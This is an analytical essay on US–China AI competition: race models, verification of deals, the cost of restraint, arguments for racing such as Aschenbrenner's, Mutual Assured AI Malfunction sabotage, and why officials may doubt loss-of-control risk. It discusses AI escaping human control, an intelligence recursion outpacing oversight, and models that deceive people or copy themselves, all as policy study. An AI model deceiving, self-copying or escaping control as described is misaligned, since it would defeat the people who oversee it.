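In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

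A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0 it does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium equals its lead divided by the enmity (up to a maximum of 1). Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses safety of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and the second team values that success at 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake.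 If the leader chose any more safety, the second team would cut its own and overtake.

A longer lead therefore makes the leader safer in this model, which is a point in favour of export controls. Anthropic makes a similar argument in two scenarios for 2028. It expects the United States to be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its compute advantage, although Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in their having fewer chips. But greater enmity makes the leader less safe in the model. If controls double both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety does not change.

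Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows even its own. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
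| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both increase the danger here, though extra teams can reduce it in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. A lower μ also increases the danger, because skill then matters less and a team gains more by cutting corners. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

Surprisingly, information about where teams stand is dangerous, because a leader that can see a close competitor knows it needs to take a risk. Without that information, a team cannot tell whether it needs to.

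The model leaves out misuse and governments, and it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. It caps enmity at 1, which rules out anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The teams choose once and cannot sign an agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could move them away from the equilibrium. The model therefore explains why a worried developer might still cut corners on safety, but it does not show whether a deal would hold.

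### Why a deal depends on verification

A deal holds only if each side can check what the other is doing. If the rival secretly carries on, the government has in effect slowed down alone, which damages both safety and the country's lead. In the illustrative formula, e falls from 0.4 to 0.1, because the rival's AI is still advancing and could itself escape control. g falls from 0 to −1, and the value of the deal drops from 2.7 to −0.7.

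The risk of cheating that a government will accept depends on how much it cares about the lead. With w at 1, the deal is worth signing unless the chance of undetected cheating exceeds about 79 percent. With w at 10, the limit is about 22 percent. A government preoccupied with its rival may therefore reject a loosely monitored deal even if it sincerely fears loss of control, so observers can learn much about its beliefs only from its response to a deal with good verification.

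Amodei's plan for pacing begins with verification. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then coordinate, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. But evaluators invited by an American company may not convince Beijing, and Washington would want equally good access to Chinese laboratories.

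Chips may be easier to monitor than people. Astral Codex Ten describes tags that would let governments track where chips are and how they are used. The tags would help stop smuggling and monitor an international pause, so a government that built them to enforce its export controls would already have part of what it needed for reciprocal restraint.

Inspectors who check whether a rival has slowed down will also learn how capable it is, and in the race model, that knowledge makes an unrestrained race more dangerous. If the deal then collapsed, both sides might be worse off than if they had never inspected each other. Secrecy is not a good alternative because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes trust and agreement harder. Inspectors could perhaps reduce the problem by reporting only whether a developer had stayed within an agreed limit.

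Verification would not settle what the limits should be. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. A freeze at current levels could end China's hope of catching up, in which case g would be negative for China even if both sides complied fully. Threats might also confirm existing suspicions in China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate about slowing down as attempts to contain China.

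None of this rules out talks, even between governments that need inspectors because they don't fully trust each other. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss loss of control despite their lack of trust.

### Does restraint really cost the lead?

American politicians often treat it as obvious that restraint would reduce their country's lead in AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China. President Trump also did not want to give up that edge, according to ABC News' *Trump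 downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it:

- a burst of speed produces a lead that lasts
- regulation slows developers down enough to matter
- getting there first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away

The article cites China's rapid progress as evidence against the first assumption. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much computing infrastructure as China and almost twelve times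 as much private investment. Ideas spread through published research, people changing jobs, and sometimes theft.

These figures probably make the gap look smaller than it was. When models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together even if one is considerably better at harder work. Still, Sacks's own estimate is under a year, so the two sides largely agree on how far ahead the best American model is.

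It is less clear what they should conclude from a short lead. A lead that lasts only months is not worth giving up safety rules for, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues. But a shorter lead is also easier to lose, since a country that is six months ahead loses its lead if it pauses development for six months.

The article's evidence on the second assumption includes cases where regulation did little harm or even helped. After Congress reformed the American drug regulator's review process, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, and approvals rose. China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The article also gives an example of regulation going wrong, the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

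This is good evidence that not every rule is ruinous, but it doesn't apply to proposals to slow AI down. Drug reviewers were trying to approve safe drugs sooner, whereas people who want to slow AI down are asking for the delay itself, so a better-designed pause would not shorten it.

Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates that ordinary safety rules would shrink an American model from 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times. The bills under discussion in 2025 mostly required large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities and report the results. The testing might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the perhaps $25 billion or more needed to train a leading model. People at AI companies suggested a figure ten times higher, or about 1 percent, to allow for staff and delay. The estimate adds another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits. Chip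 sales to China could shrink the compute advantage far more.

The post points out that some of the people who warn most loudly that safety rules will make the US lose the race, including Sacks, have also favoured selling more chips to China. That is hard to explain if they care most about the lead. They may believe such sales keep China dependent on American technology, or they may just dislike regulation.

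Parrack gives the strongest answer to the claim that America's lead is too short-lived to matter, arguing that the real advantage is several years of compute, not a few months of research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. Such a laboratory could use part of its advantage for safety and still keep pace.

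If this is right, the lead is more durable than *Mutually Assured Deregulation* suggests, but the conclusion about restraint is much the same. Parrack thinks the United States can cap the compute that companies spend on research and still deploy AI widely. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. Slowing down might not even delay progress much, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had recently set OpenAI back by weeks to months. More time would also let laboratories improve their security, which matters because a lead is not worth much if China can steal it overnight.

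The concentration problem that CSIS raises weakens the argument. If China can gather enough chips in one laboratory, a large American advantage in national compute may not stop that laboratory from reaching the frontier first while American companies hold back. The argument also assumes that export controls keep working. If Washington allowed large chip sales, the compute advantage that was supposed to make restraint possible would gradually disappear. A government that wanted to slow down at home would therefore have more reason than before to enforce the controls.

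If the United States slowed its AI development, its rival might also slow down, even without an agreement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how quickly American advances spread, and some developers learn directly from the outputs of other companies' models. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that slowing American AI would therefore probably slow open models elsewhere as well. The American lead would then shrink less than the length of the slowdown implies. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is, and it would be weakest once a Chinese laboratory had caught up and no longer had a more advanced developer to learn from.

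In the illustration, slowing down unilaterally becomes worthwhile once the lost lead is worth less than 0.3. Testing and reporting rules probably meet that condition easily, and a modest cap on research compute may meet it while the chip advantage lasts, but a slowdown of many years would not. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take that long and that the American lead is "nowhere near" enough, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He advises pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing.

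## When misuse calls for restraint and loss of control is used to justify racing

Fear of misuse and fear of loss of control can each be used to argue for either restraint or racing. Someone who fears terrorists may want to stop American companies from publishing their models. Someone who fears loss of control may want the United States to race, so that it gains enough of a lead to take its time over safety. Both arguments have serious defenders, so logic alone cannot explain why misuse framing fits national rivalry better. The explanation also depends on which arguments governments find easiest to accept.

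### Limits at home against terrorists

Suppose an American developer has a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Export controls on chips do little to stop a terrorist who can download the weights, so the remedies that would help fall on the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues favour export controls, but they also propose:

- an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists
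- identity checks, so that a verified virologist gets full access while an anonymous user does not
- compulsory government tests of a model's safeguards, partly because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge about weapons secret
- a legal presumption that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause very serious harm

They stop short of licensing, because good practice changes quickly and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. A developer that built its business on publishing models could still lose a great deal under these rules, and testing could delay other companies' releases. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, supporters of a hands-off policy oppose even tests for weapons capabilities, arguing that they would hold back innovation and let China win. People raise the same objection to slowing down, and it seems to come from the burden a rule creates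 at home, whichever danger the rule addresses.

Restrictions on publishing also share a weakness with slowing down alone. If American companies withhold their most dangerous models while Chinese companies publish equally capable ones, terrorists will download the Chinese models. The American companies will lose users for little gain in safety, so the restrictions work well only if China adopts them too. But compliance would be much easier to check than with a slowdown, because a company can hardly publish a model worldwide without other governments noticing. A government that feared terrorists therefore could not cite poor verification as the reason for refusing even a mutual ban on publishing.

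Rivals have cooperated against this kind of danger before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that Washington could similarly encourage China to keep track of its AI chips. If the American government cared only about weakening China, it would have little reason to care whether Chinese chips went missing.

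The proposal still mixes terrorism with rivalry. It calls for tracking chips to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, but its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that secretly sends its chips on to China. The same inspections would catch both kinds of buyer, so Chinese officials could reasonably wonder which kind Washington meant to stop.

### Racing to have time for safety

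Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing on safety grounds in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". According to Fortune (2025), he wanted it to do for AI what the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had done for the Cold War, when Kennan tried to alert American leaders to the Soviet threat. The relevant chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, contains an argument with roughly these steps:

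1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage, and a lead of a few months might be enough.
2. China can catch up by building more power stations and data centres and by stealing American research. If it is also less cautious, it could get there first.
3. Superhuman AI will be hard to control, so the leader may have to slow down at critical moments, for example by waiting six months.
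4. A treaty would not hold, because either side could break it with a secret crash programme and win.
5. The United States therefore needs a long lead, and can "cash in" part of it for safety.
6. Once it is clearly winning, it can offer China a deal that includes safety rules.

The first step draws on the Gulf War. American-led forces beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years.

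The fourth step relies on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would have gained little. If both had agreed to have none, the first to cheat could have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would resemble the second case.

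Without the risk of losing control, there would still be a military case for racing, but less reason to insist on a lead of two years when two months might be enough to win. The argument for racing shifts some of the blame abroad, on the grounds that a careless rival forces everyone to hurry.

The main problem is that the first and fifth steps conflict. If a few months could decide who dominates the world, a government will be very reluctant to give up six of them. A two-year lead would leave ample time after a six-month pause, but the six to nine months that David Sacks estimated would not. Officials would also have to be confident about the size of their lead just when the rival had most reason to hide its progress. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader safer, but greater enmity cancels the gain. Describing AI as a struggle for the survival of the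 free world is unlikely to reduce enmity.

Offering a deal is also risky, because China will have the strongest reason to attack American data centres when it becomes clear that the United States will win. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would prevent an attack, but he expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", at least early on.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to treat AI increasingly as a security matter, but it loosened its export controls. That puts at risk the lead he wanted to reserve for safety.

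Politicians can also adopt the call to race and leave out the caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its developers intended. The fifth step justifies seeking a lead only if someone intends to use it for safety.

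### Sabotage as a remedy

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a bid for dominance like the one Aschenbrenner proposes, but like him, they treat loss of control as a matter between states. Their main concern is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that tried this at full speed would probably lose control.

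A state's AI project threatens its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of the AI, because losing control endangers everyone and keeping it may let the state dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

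Sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, with missiles as a later resort. To keep this from turning into a war, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. The paper denies advocating attacks. It describes the standoff as something that may soon exist anyway and that governments could make more stable.

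Deterrence is less useful against terrorists, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny them the means to attack. Their summary of threats and responses splits loss of control into three parts.

| Danger | Main response |
|---|---|
| A rival state builds an AI superweapon | Deterrence |
| Terrorists use AI | Keep chips, weights and dangerous capabilities from them |
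| Somebody deliberately releases an AI agent without safeguards | The same as for terrorists |
| A state loses control while automating AI research | Deterrence |
| People gradually hand over important decisions to AI | Better forecasting, and legal duties for AI systems |

Deterrence fits rivalry because the damage falls on a foreign project. A government could adopt it without believing in loss of control, since fear of a Chinese superweapon would justify the same sabotage. American threats against Chinese data centres would therefore be poor evidence that American officials feared loss of control.

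But the strategy also applies to the United States. China could threaten American projects on the same grounds, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise Washington against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. A government that accepted the whole strategy would have to show considerable restraint by giving up its own attempt at dominance.

Rivals might well doubt the threats. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and find it hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. A state would be more willing to take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly, but by then the state might have little time to act.

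### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They argue that if both of these assumptions behind a race are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war, because China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid this if China did not realise how important superintelligence was, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. It could try to keep the project secret, but such enormous data centres would be very difficult to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time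 to spare for safety. This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, because the long lead that is supposed to give the United States time for safety is also what would provoke an attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in ability, which would leave researchers little time to find ways of controlling the new system. An AI that could defeat any army could also overwhelm the country that built it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over other Americans, which would threaten the democracy they had set out to defend.

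One of their examples shows why a state might race anyway. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad whether or not China keeps control. Racing then looks less dangerous than holding back.

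The government in this example fully believes that loss of control is a risk and still races, but it would choose not to race if verification cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one country, using their numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
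| Country races | 2 | 1 |

The country does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better as long as p is more than one ninth (about 11 percent). On this reasoning, verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough to justify holding back.

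The result depends on how much better it is to hold back together than to race alone. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be more than 50 percent. If mutual restraint stayed at 10 but racing alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A government that doubts both loss of control and the danger of war may well see the situation that way.

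The assumption of a decisive advantage is probably the weakest in the debate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Nobody could rehearse such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, falling behind need not be fatal, which removes much of the case for racing and much of the argument that racing would provoke a war. Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AI will help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, a kind of misuse that threatens every state.

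Leaders may still race for a military advantage that does not exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

Verification is the other weak point. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and has few uses in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman use this idea to argue that a treaty on superintelligence could work, because the largest training projects would stand out. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are much less hopeful about AI. They think its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets.

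Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth at present. A company that trains a model to sell to businesses needs much the same data centre as one that hopes to automate AI research, so a satellite picture would not show the difference. A limit on the size of all training runs would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial models. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

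### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the rival might win, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of AI. They also point out that Aschenbrenner assumes China will not attack before the United States has won, and that Washington will then be able to make Beijing accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese regime without unacceptable losses.

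They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. China has not shown the secrecy and control over technology typical of the nuclear arms race, and its public statements do not suggest a rush. American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But talk of a race could start one by convincing Beijing that it has to compete. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly complains that "Situational Awareness" makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

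Evidence about China is limited because a secret programme would not appear in public statements. Aschenbrenner expected China to begin an all-out effort once the importance of AI became obvious, and did not claim in 2024 that it had already begun. China's apparent restraint in 2026 makes racing less urgent, but does not show that he was wrong about what China will do later.

Rendall and colleagues would rather see the United States share its safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so Washington could offer China safety methods even without a treaty.

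This could reduce the risk of loss of control without limiting American companies or giving up much of the lead. Some methods would need care, since a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to an army. But if a government showed no interest even in sharing methods with little military value, that would be some evidence that it did not take the danger very seriously.

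### Existential risk and weaker standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used talk of an arms race and existential risk together to hurry AI into weapons and critical infrastructure, with weaker checks than engineers apply to other dangerous technology. A system that sometimes fails and kills people can seem acceptable when the alternative is defeat or extinction.

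They compare this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb "Little Boy" and later pioneered the analysis of risks from nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Starr worked during a nuclear arms race and supported the use of the bomb against Japan, but still thought nuclear power needed limits.

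AI has no agreed limit of this kind, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that its developers have set their own. They call the result "safety revisionism". Developers use established engineering terms such as "safety case" (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) but apply them to much looser practices.

This criticism fits some writers better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about both extinction and foreign rivals, but they want governments to keep the risk of losing control close to three in a million, a strict limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. But they also want armed forces to bring AI into command and control, and suggest that human approval of every minor engagement may be less important than approval of serious attacks. These proposals are much closer to what Khlaaf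 and Myers West object to.

It is also hard to know how much talk of extinction contributed to lower standards. Companies wanted military contracts and armed forces wanted new weapons, so standards might have fallen even if nobody had mentioned existential risk.

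## How to tell political convenience from disbelief

Suppose two governments read the same report on AI. One doubts that a developer could lose control of its system. The other thinks it quite likely but doesn't want to slow down its own developers. Both tighten export controls, pay for better cyber defences and leave their developers alone. Nobody could tell from these policies which government doubted the risk and which found slowing down inconvenient. In the illustrative model too, slowing down alone can look like a bad idea either because the probability of harm is low or because the government puts a heavy weight on keeping its lead.

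Officials' public statements help a little in judging what they believe. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected statements from policymakers and the experts who advise them. Experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control. The American congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, and a Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. But Wasil and Durgin looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views are, and they had no access to private discussions. Surveys of officials are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on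 AI, a survey of 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery.

Even a good survey of national officials might not show whether they doubted a risk before they opposed the policy meant to address it. When Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) questioned more than 1,000 Americans about climate change, Democrats, Republicans and independents who believed in it more strongly also gave more support to a carbon tax or an emissions trading scheme. This suggests that belief leads to support, but as the researchers point out, people may also doubt the problem because they dislike the policy. An official who doubts loss of control and opposes slowing down could have reached either opinion first.

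### Three versions of the convenience explanation

Officials might believe in the risk and keep quiet about it. A minister who admits a danger will be asked what the government is doing about it, and it is awkward to answer that it is doing nothing because of China, so terrorists are an easier subject. If officials are hiding their belief, they should express more worry in private papers than in speeches. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King that warns of foreign adversaries, terrorists and AI-assisted weapons, and the quoted passage does not mention loss of control. This is poor evidence of a hidden belief, because the senators may have worried more about weapons. In the same year, four other senators asked congressional committees to assess the likelihood of artificial general intelligence and the scale of its risks.

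Officials might instead believe in the risk, perhaps openly, but think that acting alone is useless. Many campaigners for a pause think much the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* observes that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the activist group Pause AI, which mainly wants a treaty that China would also sign. An official who refuses to slow down alone may agree with the campaigners about the danger. Whether to call this "convenience" is debatable, since rivalry blocks the remedy without anyone being evasive. Someone who sincerely holds this view should be pressing for an agreement with the rival, so an official who cites China but shows no interest in one is probably making an excuse.

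The remaining possibility is that officials' dislike of the remedy shapes what they believe. They sincerely doubt that developers will lose control, and their private papers match their speeches, but they would doubt it less if the remedy were more acceptable to them. In this version of motivated disbelief, the belief explanation is correct but incomplete. Officials do act on their doubts, but some of those doubts come from their dislike of the remedy. This version is the hardest to distinguish from plain disbelief, though psychologists have tested the mechanism on other topics.

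### Doubting a problem because of its solution

Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the solutions usually offered for it. They reported four studies, some correlational and some experimental.

In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then assessed a policy response. Some saw a government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others saw a free-market policy, such as new green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 percent of Republicans who saw the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55 percent of those who saw the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In another experiment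 on violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the crime when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

A gap of 33 percentage points is very large, but each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. The climate sample included Democrats, and the researchers split it between two policies, so each Republican percentage probably comes from a few dozen people. The researchers themselves wanted larger samples.

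Later work supports the general idea more than the size of the effect. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, reviewed experiments on changing people's minds about the climate and concluded that conservatives may be especially sensitive to the type of solution and to whether it involves a tax. They also noted that few of the studies on policy wording measured what people did. Dan Kahan of Yale and four colleagues reported a similar effect, finding that people who learned about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, were less polarised over climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, argues that the experiment did not show this because its premise was wrong.

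Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 for *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, a larger study that offers related evidence but is not a replication. Participants favoured adapting to the effects of climate change over reducing its causes, and favoured adaptation even more when the questions about it mentioned only extreme weather. The difference appeared in both their beliefs about the need for action and their support for policies, but the wording did not change what they said they would do themselves. Adaptation is a bit like defence against misuse, since it deals with the harm without restricting the industry that contributes to it.

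Bayes and colleagues also matched the two sets of policies closely. Both included more government regulation and new costs for business, so a dislike of regulation cannot fully explain why Republicans preferred adaptation. Party loyalty may also matter, and the preference was strongest among people who identified strongly as Republicans. Van Boven and colleagues similarly found that most Republicans believed in climate change, and that both voters and politicians tended to support whatever policy came from their own party. Their evidence included interviews with four former members of Congress.

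These studies make motivated disbelief about AI plausible but don't establish it. Most participants were ordinary citizens answering questions on a subject that already divided the parties. Ministers have scientific advisers and secret briefings, which might correct a convenient belief or only give them better arguments for it. A direct test would give all officials the same evidence about loss of control, but tell half that the remedy is a pause by their country alone and the other half that it is a verified joint pause. It would then ask them how likely loss of control is. If the second group gave higher estimates, the proposed remedy would be affecting officials' belief in the danger.

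### Experiments on talk of a race

Researchers have tested whether messages about an AI race change people's views, though they have mostly measured something other than support for regulation. In June 2018, GovAI (2019), a research centre for AI governance, surveyed 2,000 American adults. All of them read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

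- a national security official saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead
- Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning and appealing for AI to serve all of humanity

The participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports only one effect, which was that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. This is weak evidence, because three messages and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, and Hawking's similar warning did not produce the same one.

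Answers to the two statements, on cooperation and on military investment, were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. Many people evidently did not see the trade-off that the convenience explanation assumes officials see. The experiment also concerned war rather than loss of control, and neither statement was about rules for American companies.

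*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on politicians. Working with a think tank, Schiff and Schiff sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others only described the organisation. Compared with the description, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, measured by link clicks and webinar registration and attendance. The experiment also varied whether the emails stressed technological competition or ethics, and the two did equally well.

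According to the researchers' account on The Living Library, one of the stories was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. If politicians were especially responsive to mentions of China, the study might have shown it. But state legislators don't conduct foreign policy, a wrongful arrest is very different from loss of control, and clicking on a link doesn't commit anyone to anything.

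Some surveys at least include questions about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, and whether it required regulation. But a link between the two answers would be only a correlation, with the same problem as the correlation in the climate survey.

American polls appear to disagree about the trade-off between restricting AI and staying ahead of China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, found that more people chose Chinese leadership in AI than rapid American development as the greater danger. It concluded that the threat from China can reduce support for restrictions, though even in that poll only a minority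 wanted rapid development.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives a similar impression. This probably conflicts less with support for strict rules than it seems to, since people can want both. Voters do not seem to be forcing American officials to put leading first.

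### Four other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that misuse has clearer evidence and more precedents. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and terrorists used chemical weapons before modern AI existed. Until recently, the case for loss of control rested mostly on laboratory tests and theoretical arguments. A government that followed the evidence might therefore act on misuse without considering rivalry. This is the most persuasive form of the belief explanation, but it explains concern about fraud and hacking better than concern about the worst kinds of misuse. Officials take the danger of a mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen seriously even though nobody has yet carried one out.

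Governments also have agencies for dealing with misuse, such as customs, export licensing offices, counter-terrorism police and intelligence services. These have staff and legal powers, and can add AI to their existing work. For loss of control, most governments have at best a small, recently created AI institute. If this lack of institutions is the main obstacle, action on loss of control should increase as the new institutions grow, even while the race continues.

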